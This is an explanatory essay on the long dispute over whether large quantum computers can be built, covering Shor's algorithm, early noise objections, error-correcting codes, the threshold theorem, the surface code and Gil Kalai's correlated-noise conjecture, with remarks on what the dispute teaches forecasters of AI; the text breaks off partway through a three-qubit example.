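# Quantum computing feasibility disputes and what they teach about forecasting AI capabilities

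## What was in dispute about quantum computers

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the quantum states of physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. For a few kinds of problem, it could in theory finish in days a calculation that would take an ordinary computer millions of years. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed the idea in 1981 as a way to simulate molecules and materials, and for more than a decade only specialists took an interest in it. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that such a machine could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians have argued ever since about whether anyone can build a large one, how long that would take, and what it would be good for.

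### Qubits, entanglement and gates

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits. In *Quantum computing 40 years later*, Preskill (2021) writes a qubit's state as $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, a combination (or superposition) of the two values, where $a$ and $b$ are complex numbers, called amplitudes, with $|a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and it leaves the qubit in whichever state came up, so the original amplitudes are lost.

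A set of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for each possible string of $n$ bits. For 300 qubits that is about $10^{90}$ numbers, more than anyone could write down using every atom in the visible universe. Measuring those qubits still yields only 300 bits, so the popular picture of a machine that tries every answer at once is wrong, as Aaronson (2024) tells lay audiences in *Quantum Computing*. Quantum algorithms instead rely on the fact that amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel. The designer has to make the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right one add up. People know how to do that, with a very large gain in speed, for only a few practical problems.

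Most states of many qubits are entangled, which means that describing each part separately does not fully describe the whole. *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (Preskill, 2012) compares such a state to a 100-page book. Reading ten pages of an ordinary book reveals about a tenth of its content, but reading ten pages of the quantum book reveals almost nothing, because nearly all the information is in the correlations between pages.

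A quantum program is a sequence of elementary steps, called gates, followed by a measurement. Each gate changes the state of one or two qubits in a controlled way. One common gate, the CNOT, flips a second qubit if the first is 1. If the first qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second starts at 0, the gate puts the pair in the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. Each qubit, measured alone, is equally likely to give 0 or 1, yet the two results always agree. This is a Bell state, the simplest case of entanglement, and one long-running skeptical argument concerns how noise must affect such entangled pairs.

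### Why noise hurts a quantum computer more

Noise here means any unwanted change to the qubits. Digital electronics tolerate a good deal of it because a voltage that is slightly off still counts as a 0 or a 1, and the next circuit restores it to its proper level. Qubits have no such levels, so if a gate turns the amplitudes a little too far, the result is a valid but wrong state. *Entanglement and Quantum Error Correction with Superconducting Qubits* (2013) points out that nothing stops these small errors from building up as a program runs.

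The environment also disturbs qubits. Any stray interaction entangles a qubit with its surroundings, which has the same effect as an unwanted measurement. Physicists call this decoherence. It is harmless in an ordinary computer and can even help, as Preskill notes, because friction makes accidental bit flips less likely, but in a quantum computer it destroys the superpositions on which the calculation depends. A qubit can also suffer a phase error, a change in the relation between its two amplitudes (such as a plus sign turning into a minus), which has no equivalent in a classical bit.

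The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to keep several copies of the information and take a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring the state to look for errors disturbs it. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls that people saw these two facts as obstacles to any kind of quantum error correction. In 1995 and 1996, he and others got around them by spreading the information of one qubit over an entangled group, so that measurements on the group reveal the errors without revealing the information.

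Each member of the group is a physical qubit, a piece of hardware, and the protected unit they jointly encode is a logical qubit. Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* (June 2026) gives 100 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit as the usual figure. The mathematician Gil Kalai, the best-known skeptic, put it at 100 to 500 in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018). The two sides therefore roughly agreed on how many physical qubits were needed, but disagreed about whether combining them would produce a working logical qubit. By the end of 1996, theorists had proved the threshold theorem, which shows that computations of any length are possible if the noise is weak enough and not too strongly correlated. The method is fault tolerance, which means computing on encoded qubits in such a way that faults in the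 parts, including the parts that do the correcting, do not spoil the result.

In a December 2025 talk, published by Quantum Frontiers as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, Preskill said that existing machines could run thousands of two-qubit gates, but that the wide range of hoped-for applications needs billions or trillions. The better superconducting machines at the time made an error about once in a thousand such gates. At that rate, a program of a billion gates would have about a million errors without error correction.

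### What Shor's algorithm does

Before 1994, quantum computers were known to have advantages only on artificial problems. Daniel Simon devised one of these problems, and it gave Shor his starting point. Simon submitted his paper to a conference where Shor sat on the committee. Shor argued for accepting it but was outvoted. Simon's method found the hidden period of a function, the interval at which its values repeat. Shor knew that the discrete logarithm, a famous problem in cryptography, also involved a period. He solved it in April 1994 and had an algorithm for factoring the same week.

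Factoring matters because RSA, a widely used encryption system, publishes a large number that is the product of two primes and keeps the primes secret. Multiplying the primes is easy, and no known method recovers them on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time if they are large. A small case shows how a period gives them away. To factor 15, pick a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and write down the remainders when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, and then repeat, so the period is 4. Now take the power at half the period: $7^2$ leaves remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (In general one takes the greatest common divisor of each neighbor with the number to be factored, and an unlucky first pick means trying another.)

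For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and computes all their remainders in one pass. Measuring at that point would give only one random remainder, which isn't enough to find the period. The machine instead applies a quantum Fourier transform, a sequence of gates that makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the period. An ordinary computer then uses the measured result to calculate the period and, from it, the factors.

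*Quantum Error Correction* (2019), a review of the field, says that the result "sparked both interest and concern" and that the algorithm assumed a computer perfectly isolated from its environment. Physicists who had spent their careers fighting decoherence challenged that assumption. Preskill names Rolf Landauer, Bill Unruh and Serge Haroche among them. Haroche and a colleague called the quantum computer the computer scientist's dream and the experimenter's nightmare.

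Others thought Shor had found a flaw in the model. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, recounts the reaction of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who compared Shor's algorithm to an older one by Adi Shamir. Shamir's algorithm is mathematically correct and also factors very quickly, but it requires an imaginary machine that can multiply numbers of any length in a single step. On this view, a proof that quantum computers could factor quickly was a reason to suspect that the theory left out some physical constraint.

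### Possible, when, and useful for what

Arguments about whether quantum computing "works" tend to conflate three questions: whether a large machine is possible in principle, when one will be built, and what it will be useful for. A person's answer to one is a poor predictor of their answers to the others.

Kalai and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, agree that a large fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm and that this is beyond known classical methods. They disagree about whether such a machine is possible. Kalai has long held that computationally superior quantum computers are "inherently impossible". At the end of 2025, Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that he had almost stopped wondering whether Kalai might be right.

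People who accept that large quantum computers are possible in principle disagree widely about when they will arrive. William Oliver, an MIT professor who co-founded a quantum computing company, told Scientific American that larger-scale machines might be about 20 years away. Aaronson will not name a year, but the experiments of 2025 led him to take the companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously.

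Even the people who sell quantum computers disagree about what they are useful for. Subodh Kulkarni, who runs the hardware company Rigetti, talks about drug discovery, weather forecasting and finance. Oliver, who also has his own company, says it is "just simply not true" that quantum computers are faster at everything, and that they are faster only on problems with a certain internal structure. Aaronson's list of uses has barely changed in 25 years: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of today's encryption, and eventually some modest gains elsewhere.

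The first two questions partly overlap. Preskill asked in 2012 whether controlling large quantum systems is "really, really hard" or "ridiculously hard". The first would mean a few decades of work, and the second would mean centuries, if it ever happened. A forecaster who expects centuries and a skeptic who expects never would bet the same way on any date that matters to them, but they would react differently to evidence. A working machine would refute the skeptic, while a long delay would prove nothing. Kalai himself doesn't expect a theorem showing that quantum computers are impossible, and looks to experiments for the answer.

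### Who argued, and where things stand

The theorists of fault tolerance held that the problem of noise was solved in principle and that what remained was very hard engineering. Among them, John Preskill of Caltech has written the most cited assessments of the state of the field. Dorit Aharonov, with Michael Ben-Or, proved one of the first versions of the threshold theorem. Aaronson has been this side's most active public debater, and he attacks inflated claims for quantum computers as readily as claims that they cannot work.

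The skeptics in principle did not share a single theory.

- Kalai accepts quantum mechanics and conjectures that noise on entangled qubits is correlated in a way that defeats error correction.
- Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at Montpellier, argued that no one could control the roughly $10^{300}$ continuous parameters of a thousand-qubit machine. Dyakonov (2014), in *Prospects for quantum computing*, called the prospects "extremely doubtful".
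- Levin doubts quantum mechanics itself, at least in the regime where these machines would operate.
- Robert Alicki, a physicist, argued from thermodynamics that the assumptions behind fault tolerance may not be consistent with one another.

The philosopher Amit Hagar is harder to place, but he comes closest to being an agnostic. In 2009 he questioned what the threshold theorems mean physically. He was doubting how much the proofs establish, not necessarily predicting that the machines will fail. Many people are also agnostic about dates. Alaina Green, who works on quantum hardware at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that she was unwilling to predict a date and would be surprised to find a physicist who would.

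Another group includes the companies building quantum computers, such as Google, IBM, Quantinuum and Rigetti, and their investors. Venture capitalists put $1.2 billion into the field in 2023. In December 2026 the European Commission announced plans for up to 50 billion euros in funding for quantum computing and AI combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026).

As of December 2026, error correction works in laboratories. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) describes a fault-tolerant computation on logical qubits in which conventional graphics processors worked out the errors while the program ran. No public machine has broken encryption in actual use, and *Quantum and Cybersecurity* (Townsend, 2026) still treats "Q-Day", the day that happens, as something for experts to estimate. Only a minority of researchers now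 think that usefully large machines are impossible. Kalai is still among them and regards his conjecture as open. Craig Gidney, who calculates how large a code-breaking machine would have to be, confidently disagrees with Kalai, but he commented under Aaronson's post that ordinary errors in existing experiments could still hide a nasty surprise. He intends to declare victory over the skeptics when basic logical operations fail about once in a trillion.

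### Why forecasters of AI might care

Most arguments about the future of AI are too recent, or too loosely worded, for anyone to check who was right. The quantum dispute has run for more than thirty years, and both sides published their reasons before the outcome was known. Parts of it have since been settled. In mid-1995 nobody knew whether quantum error correction could work, and two years later Preskill's *Reliable Quantum Computers* reported that the apparent obstacles had been overcome. The same three questions arise about quantum computers and transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution: whether they are possible, when they will come, and what they will do. But the two fields differ greatly. Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, observes that practice has run far ahead of theory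 in AI, while in quantum computing practitioners have been trying to catch up with theory since the mid-1990s.

Forecasters are usually judged by calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 percent come true. Testing calibration requires probabilities and dates, and for much of its history the dispute over quantum computers had neither. In 1997 Preskill wrote that many in the field hoped for practical quantum computers "some time during the 21st century", which nobody can prove wrong before 2100.

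## The first noise objection and the threshold theorem, 1994 to 1998

Physicists raised the noise objection within weeks of Shor's discovery. In May 1994 the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani presented the new algorithm at a workshop in Santa Fe, which Bill Unruh and Rolf Landauer attended. Both doubted that a quantum computer could survive its errors, though they had different errors in mind. Two years later Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond made rough estimates of the problem's size. All of them were right about a machine without error correction, but the theorists' reply, the threshold theorem, concerned a machine that corrects errors faster than they occur.

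### The case against an uncorrected machine

Unruh, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, had come to decoherence through his work on black holes. Unruh's *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, written the same year as the workshop, treats the simplest case: a memory of $L$ qubits that only has to hold its state while the calculation runs. Heat in the surroundings disturbs each qubit separately. It never flips a stored 0 or 1, but it wears away the superposition. If $J$ is the fraction of coherence that one qubit keeps, the probability that the whole memory is still in the right state is

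$$\left(\frac{1+J}{2}\right)^L \approx e^{-L(1-J)/2}.$$

Each extra qubit multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, which is less than one. If each qubit loses 1 percent of its coherence, a memory of 1,000 qubits survives about once in 150 runs, and one of 2,000 qubits survives about once in 22,000.

One might hope to run the program again and again until it works, since anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. Unruh showed that this fails. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the number, which cancels the speed that made the quantum computer attractive. He also found that coherence drains away slowly at first and much faster after a certain time, which depends on the temperature. A calculation that outlasts this thermal time gains little from better isolation. For a 1,000-bit number he assumed a million steps and put the thermal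 time at one kelvin at about a billionth of a second, so the computer would have to run at the frequency of visible light. (The constants in fact give a time about a hundred times shorter, which makes the requirement harsher.)

Shor did not dispute this kind of calculation. *Quantum Computers, Factoring and Decoherence* (1995), which he co-wrote, also derived a limit on the length of number a machine could factor, given the decoherence at each step. But Unruh modeled a memory that holds each bit of information in a single bare qubit. He wrote "I cannot answer this in general" about whether a computer could still be useful after losing coherence, and the only remedy he ruled out was repetition.

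Landauer, a physicist at IBM, was more worried about imprecise control than about heat. In 1961 he had shown that erasing information always dissipates some energy as heat, and he insisted that computing be treated as something physical equipment does. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) complained that quantum computing enthusiasts had described a Hamiltonian (the expression for a system's energy, which determines how it changes over time) but no apparatus, and had not asked what would happen if the real Hamiltonian differed slightly from the intended one. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Useful?*, he predicted that small errors would accumulate until the computation went off track, and that it might even turn around and run backward. Shor recalls that without error correction, a program of $N$ steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in $N$. Factoring a number used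 in cryptography takes something like a billion steps, so each step would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, which experimental physicists regarded as absolutely impossible.

Landauer suggested that every paper on quantum computing carry a footnote admitting that the proposal ignored some sources of noise and manufacturing error and "probably will not work". Lloyd's obituary of Landauer, *Head and heart of the physics of information* (1999), traces this attitude to Landauer's years as a research manager at IBM, where he watched computers based on tunnel diodes and Josephson junctions come and go. His pessimism was reasonable as a base rate, since most proposals for new computing hardware fail, but it offered no way to identify the exceptions. Landauer's 1994 paper also gives pessimists a reason for caution, since it recounts how the first quick estimates of the physical limits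 of computing, some of them his, had nearly all turned out wrong.

Haroche and Raimond, who worked in Paris on experiments with single atoms and photons, made the most quantitative case in *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996). They define a figure of merit $R = T/t$, where $T$ is how long a qubit lasts before the environment disturbs it and $t$ is how long a gate takes. For a decent chance of success, $R$ has to be about the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring a four-bit number would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so $R$ would have to be about 400,000. The required $R$ grows at least as the cube of the number's length and reaches $4 \times 10^{11}$ for a 400-bit number. With the gates of the day, which took a tenth of a millisecond, a qubit would then have to last a year.

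They also explained why engineers could not simply speed up the gates and lengthen the lifetimes. In an ion trap, a laser performs the gate. A stronger laser makes the gate faster but also makes an unwanted jump to another energy level more likely, which destroys the qubit's state. They calculated that $R$ for gates of this type could not go much above $3 \times 10^6$. Such a computer could factor a four-bit number at most, "if nothing is done to correct for decoherence".

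Haroche and Raimond knew about the new error-correcting codes and devoted a few paragraphs to these "watchdogs", as they called them. They objected that any lapse would lose coherence and that an imperfect correction would add errors of its own. They were right to raise this, but Shor had already answered much of it in a paper written that May. In November, Monroe and Wineland, whose ion trap Haroche and Raimond had used as an example, wrote to the magazine. Their letter, *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable* (1996), passed on word from Shor that correction might work once $R$ reached some fixed value between $10^4$ and $10^8$, "regardless of the number of operations". Their own gate had an $R$ of about 10.

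That phrase was the crux. For Haroche and Raimond, every longer calculation needed better hardware. If Shor was right, hardware that passed a fixed mark would be good enough for a calculation of any length, and even their own ceiling of $3 \times 10^6$ might lie above that mark. They replied that codes would put a tremendous load on experiments that were already very hard, and that time would settle the matter, perhaps in a decade. (Haroche and Wineland went on to share the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics.)

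### Spreading a qubit without copying it

The proof that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state takes a few lines. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|00\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|11\rangle$. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the same machine turns $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ into

$$a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle.$$

Two true copies would instead be

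$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle) = a^2|00\rangle + ab|01\rangle + ab|10\rangle + b^2|11\rangle.$$

The two expressions agree only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, meaning the qubit was an ordinary bit. This rules out saving the state of a quantum program partway through. It also rules out the method that John von Neumann analyzed for classical computers in 1956, which keeps many copies of each bit and constantly repairs the bad ones from the good ones.

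However, the state that the failed copier produces is useful. Extended to three qubits, it is $a|000\rangle + b|111\rangle$, which stores one qubit's worth of information jointly in three. Suppose one of the three flips. A machine can test whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without reading any of them individually. If only the first test fails, the first qubit has flipped. If both fail, the second has flipped. The results don't depend on $a$ or $b$, so the tests reveal nothing about the stored information and leave it intact.

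The three-qubit code doesn't correct phase errors, and it makes them three times as likely, because a phase error on any of the three qubits damages the encoded one. Shor used a gate, now called the Hadamard, that turns bit flips into phase errors and vice versa. Applying it to the three-qubit code gives a code that corrects phase errors but is vulnerable to bit flips. He then nested one code inside the other, encoding one qubit in three to correct phase errors, then encoding each of those in three qubits to correct bit flips. The resulting nine-qubit code corrects any error on any one of its qubits.

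Shor and Andrew Steane, a physicist at Oxford, separately found a smaller code with seven qubits, now usually called the Steane code. It is based on a classical code by Richard Hamming, in which the positions are numbered 1 to 7 and three checks each test whether a group of four positions contains an even number of 1s. The first check covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 1, 3, 5 and 7. If position 5 flips, the checks fail, pass and fail, in that order. Writing 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error. Physicists call this pattern of results the syndrome. Repeating the checks after applying a Hadamard to every qubit locates a phase error in the same way.

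### Turning a small error into a rare one

So far the errors have been complete flips, whereas Landauer was worried about gates that turn a qubit slightly too far. Suppose one qubit in the block has drifted in this way. The state of the block is then mostly correct, with a small admixture of the state in which that qubit has flipped:

$$\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,|\text{correct}\rangle + \delta\,|\text{flipped}\rangle.$$

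Measuring the syndrome forces the block into one of the two. With probability $1-\delta^2$, the checks detect no error, and the measurement has removed the drift exactly. With probability $\delta^2$, they detect a complete flip at a known position, which one gate undoes. For $\delta = 0.01$, a flip occurs once in 10,000 measurements. Syndrome measurement therefore returns an encoded block to discrete levels that a single qubit doesn't have.

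The method also works for entanglement with the environment. Preskill shows that anything that can happen to a single qubit is a combination of four cases: no error, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both. A code that can tell these four apart can therefore correct a continuous range of disturbances. But if two of the seven qubits flip, the syndrome points to the wrong qubit, and the "correction" turns the logical 0 into a logical 1. If qubits fail independently with a small probability $\epsilon$, this happens with a probability of order $\epsilon^2$.

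### Correcting errors with faulty parts

Haroche and Raimond's watchdog problem remained. Early work on error-correcting codes assumed that the correction itself was flawless. Under that assumption, a memory could tolerate an error rate of about 19 percent per qubit. Preskill called that figure "quite misleading" because correcting errors takes dozens of gates, each of which can fail.

The worst danger is that one fault can spread to several qubits. A CNOT gate passes a bit flip from its first qubit to its second, and a phase error from the second to the first. In the obvious parity check, one helper qubit interacts with four data qubits in turn, so a single phase error in the helper can reach several of them, and the code can repair only one. In a 1996 paper, Shor replaced the single helper with four, each interacting with only one data qubit. The machine first puts the helpers in an entangled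 state that can reveal only the parity, tests that state, and discards it if the test fails. It then repeats the syndrome measurement until it gets the same answer twice in a row, so that one false reading doesn't lead to a harmful correction. For the seven-qubit code, one full round takes 24 helpers and 24 CNOT gates.

The program also has to compute on the data without decoding it, since decoding would expose it to errors. This is simple for many gates. A CNOT between two logical qubits, for example, consists of a CNOT between the first qubits of the two blocks, another between the second qubits, and so on. A single fault then damages at most one qubit in each block, and both blocks can recover. These easy gates are not enough for general computation, so Shor had to add the Toffoli gate, which flips a qubit if two others are both 1. It is harder to apply and needs specially prepared and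 checked blocks.

With these precautions, a single fault anywhere in the circuit cannot spoil an encoded block, but two can. Error correction can therefore work even if its own operations are faulty, as long as the faults are rare enough.

### The theorem and its conditions

Shor's 1996 paper showed that better hardware could run much longer programs, but it proved less than he had hoped, because any given error rate still limited their length. Larger codes correct more errors but take longer to check, and eventually errors arrive faster than the checks can finish.

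Several groups removed the limit within months. In August 1996 Manny Knill and Raymond Laflamme, a former postdoctoral researcher of Unruh's, proved that a memory could last indefinitely if its error rate was low enough. Proofs for computation then came from Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or in Jerusalem; Alexei Kitaev; Knill, Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek; and Preskill's group at Caltech. In *Peter Shor Saved Quantum Computing*, Hagar dates Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof to November 1996. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek published theirs in *Science* in 1998.

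The threshold theorem can be put as follows. There is a fixed error rate $p_{th}$, greater than zero, such that if every elementary operation fails with a probability below it, a machine can run a program of any length with as small a chance of failure as anyone likes. The extra qubits and time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the program's length. The simplest proofs rely on these conditions:

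- Faults are random. If every gate errs in the same direction, the amplitudes of the errors add up, and the damage grows much faster. Preskill estimated that in the worst case the tolerable error rate would be about the square of the usual threshold.
- Faults are independent in space and time. If one qubit fails with probability $10^{-5}$, two particular qubits fail together with probability $10^{-10}$.
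- The machine can work on many qubits at once. Otherwise errors pile up in the blocks that are waiting their turn.
- Fresh qubits in a known state are available throughout, and the error rate does not rise as the machine grows.
- Qubits stay within their two states, or the machine can detect the ones that have leaked into a third state and replace them.

Several of these assumptions can be relaxed. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek already covered a much wider range of errors than simple random ones, and later proofs allowed correlations between errors that are weak or fall off with distance.

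### Why the error falls so fast

Most of these proofs rely mainly on repeating the encoding, which theorists call concatenation. A qubit is encoded in a block of seven qubits, each of those seven is encoded in its own block of seven, and so on for as many levels as needed.

Let $p$ be the error rate of a physical operation. A block fails only if two of its parts fail, so its error rate after one level is

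$$p_1 = A p^2,$$

where $A$ is roughly the number of ways in which two faults can combine to do damage. Encoding helps if $A p^2 < p$, that is, if $p < 1/A$. The threshold is therefore $p_{th} = 1/A$. At the next level the blocks play the part of the physical qubits, so $p_2 = A p_1^2$, and so on. Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $A p_k = (A p_{k-1})^2$. Each level squares the quantity $Ap$, and after $k$ levels

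$$p_k = p_{th}\left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{2^k}.$$

Preskill counted $A$ for a simplified case in which only CNOT gates fail and the helper qubits start out perfect. He got 684, which gives a threshold of about 0.0015. A fuller analysis by his group lowered the threshold to about $10^{-4}$ if gates cause most of the errors, and $10^{-5}$ if waiting qubits do.

For round numbers, take a threshold of 0.01 and hardware that errs once in 1,000 operations, so that $p/p_{th}$ is one tenth.

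| Levels of encoding | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Error rate per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 1 | 7 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 2 | 49 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 343 | $10^{-10}$ |
| 4 | 2,401 | $10^{-18}$ |

These counts leave out the helper qubits. With three levels of encoding, a program of a billion operations would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one error, and with four levels about one chance in a billion. Each level multiplies the number of qubits by seven and doubles the exponent of $p/p_{th}$. The physical qubits still undergo the exponential decay Unruh described, but the protection against errors improves faster than the number of qubits grows.

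Above the threshold, the same formula shows that encoding increases the error rate. Hardware with an error rate of 2 percent per operation has $p/p_{th} = 2$. One level of encoding raises its error rate to 4 percent, and a second raises it to 16 percent. This is why a large quantum computer can be infeasible at one error rate and feasible at another only a few times lower.

### From one in a million to one in a hundred

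The first rigorous proofs put the threshold at around one error in a million operations. Preskill's estimate of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ was easier to meet, but no laboratory was close to error rates that low. A skeptic could accept the theorem and still argue that nobody would ever get errors below the threshold.

Over the following decade the threshold rose about ten-thousandfold, largely because of the surface code, which grew out of Kitaev's proposal to store information in the overall pattern of a surface covered with qubits. Its data qubits sit on a square grid with measuring qubits between them. Each check involves at most four neighbors, so no gate has to connect distant qubits, which suits a flat chip. Because the checks are small, there are also fewer ways for two faults to combine. In 2007 Robert Raussendorf and Jim Harrington put the threshold for a scheme of this kind at 0.75 percent,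 and later estimates settled at about 1 percent.

Physicists describe the size of a surface code by its code distance, $d$, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without any check noticing. On the grid, that is the length of the shortest chain of errors from one edge to the opposite one. A code of distance $d$ corrects any $(d-1)/2$ errors and, in its usual form, takes $2d^2 - 1$ physical qubits: 17 for distance 3, 49 for distance 5, 97 for distance 7. (The seven-qubit code has distance 3.) A common rule of thumb for the logical error rate is

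$$p_L \approx 0.1\left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

At a physical error rate of one in 1,000, increasing the code distance by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold. Reaching a logical error rate of $10^{-10}$ takes a distance of 17, or 577 physical qubits per logical qubit, which is within the usual range of 100 to 1,000. At that physical error rate, the seven-qubit scheme that Preskill's group analyzed would introduce more errors than it corrected.

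Part of the rise came from better estimates rather than better codes. The early proofs made pessimistic assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, and Preskill said at the time that realistic assumptions would give higher thresholds. The surface code figures come mostly from computer simulations of particular noise models, so they are less of a guarantee than a proof.

Even so, the change greatly weakened Haroche and Raimond's arithmetic. A threshold of 1 percent corresponds to an $R$ of around 100. They had asked for $4 \times 10^{11}$ and calculated that ion traps could never go much beyond $3 \times 10^6$. Gil Kalai still called the rate of noise the first obstacle in *What is our Mundus Computationalis*, the closing statements of his 2012 debate with the physicist Aram Harrow. He wrote that hardware needed at least a thousandfold improvement even to approach the threshold. By 2025,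 the better superconducting machines had an error rate of one in 1,000, which was a thousand times too high for the first proofs but about ten times better than the surface code requires.

### What a conditional theorem settles

The original objection was that any noise above zero would make a long enough quantum computation fail, because errors accumulate as the program runs. The threshold theorem refutes this by proving that a computation can succeed even when every operation has some chance of error.

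But the theorem shows only that large machines are possible if the noise meets certain conditions, and no proof can show that the noise in a real device meets them. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 14*, lists eleven objections to quantum computing, two of which amount to denying one of these conditions: that decoherence will always be worse than the threshold, and that errors aren't independent, which is Kalai's position. Preskill had called independence "a strong assumption, and an important one", and left it to future engineers to make it roughly true. Hagar, in *Sixty Quantum Scientists Just Admitted*, returns to Unruh's and Landauer's warnings and also challenges the conventional electronics, pointing to a decoder (the ordinary computer that works out the errors from the syndromes) that runs ten times too slowly.

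These are better objections than the ones from 1994, because experiments can test them. A gate with an error rate below the threshold would disprove the claim that hardware can never get there, and anyone who thinks that errors are correlated has to say how strongly. The burden of argument also shifted in 1996 from the enthusiasts, who had been asked to explain how any machine could survive noise, to the skeptics, who now had to name the condition of the theorem that would not hold in practice.

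The theorem gave a number for how good the hardware had to be, but no indication of how fast hardware would improve. According to Lindley (2025), experimenters first demonstrated an error-correction method in 1998, and experimental progress has since been much slower than theoretical progress. Experiments clearly showed larger codes making fewer errors only from 2023 onward. Anyone who read the 1996 proofs as a sign that code-breaking machines were near would have been wrong for decades, as would anyone who took Haroche and Raimond's "decade" as the time it would take to find out.

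The early critics responded to the new results in different ways. *Quantum Supremacy or Classical Control* (2012), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, reports that Unruh "is said to have withdrawn his skepticism" after the fault-tolerance theorem. Unruh confirms the main point in Zierler's *William G. Unruh* (2021), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, where he recalls that his worries about decoherence largely went away about a year after he presented them at a workshop. However, he credits the codes of Shor and Steane and does not mention the threshold theorem. The codes surprised him because classical error correction removes errors by erasing information and giving off heat, which would itself cause decoherence in a quantum computer. He was speaking about 25 years later, so he may not remember the timing exactly.

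Landauer changed his mind less. Lloyd writes that Landauer helped the researchers he criticized, and that they developed methods to deal with the noise and manufacturing errors he kept pointing out. When he died in April 1999, he still believed that nobody would build a large quantum computer, but he had conceded that the idea was considerably more plausible than a few years before.

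## Gil Kalai's conjecture that entangled qubits have correlated errors

Gil Kalai rejects the threshold theorem's assumption that errors on different qubits are more or less independent. He argues that entangled qubits necessarily have correlated errors, so error correction, which works by entangling large groups of qubits, will always be subject to the kind of noise that makes it fail. His is the most fully developed argument against feasibility that doesn't require changing quantum mechanics.

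Kalai, a mathematician who spent most of his career at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had earlier studied how noise affects mathematical functions. He told Quantum Computing Report in April 2026 that a 2002 lecture at Yale got him interested. The lecture's title was something like "Quantum Computers, Mirage or Dream", but the speaker expressed no doubts, and Kalai thought someone should look at the skeptical side.

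### The postulates of 2006

Kalai proposed two postulates in *How Quantum Computers Can Fail* (2006). The first was that if two parts of any noisy physical system are strongly correlated, their errors are strongly correlated too. He gave the example of a forecaster who estimates the chance of rain in twenty neighboring towns. If the forecast is wrong for one town, it is probably wrong in the same direction for the next. The second postulate was that a highly entangled quantum computer would suffer bursts of errors across many qubits at once. He thought machines of 10 to 20 qubits could test both postulates, and he proposed that engineers try to build entangled pairs whose errors are almost independent as a benchmark.

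Kalai dropped the general version of his claim but kept it for qubits. He now accepts that classical computing supplies simple counterexamples, since an ordinary computer can produce strongly correlated bits and then add independent errors to them. The weather is still a helpful illustration of his claim, but it is no longer much evidence for it.

Kalai attributes the correlated errors to the way qubits become entangled. Some physical process has to connect the two qubits, and he thinks any such process exposes both to the same noise, so the pair is faulty from the start. His claim doesn't require noise to depend on whether distant qubits are entangled. He conceded in 2006 that if two qubits are far apart, a disturbance to one could not match a disturbance to the other without a signal faster than light.

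Kalai's conjecture is disputed for pairs of qubits that become entangled through other qubits, without ever interacting directly. Nobody disputes it for two qubits that have just gone through a gate together. Standard noise models already assume that a bad two-qubit gate can damage both.

### Three qubits and two gates

Kalai's September 2026 paper works through the smallest case. The machine has qubits 1, 2 and 3, and the goal is to entangle 1 with 3. The machine puts qubit 1 in an equal superposition, applies a CNOT from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3, and gets $(|000\rangle + |111\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. It then measures qubit 2 in a way that doesn't reveal whether it was 0 or 1 and, depending on the result, may apply a correction to qubit 1. This leaves qubits 1 and 3 in a Bell state.

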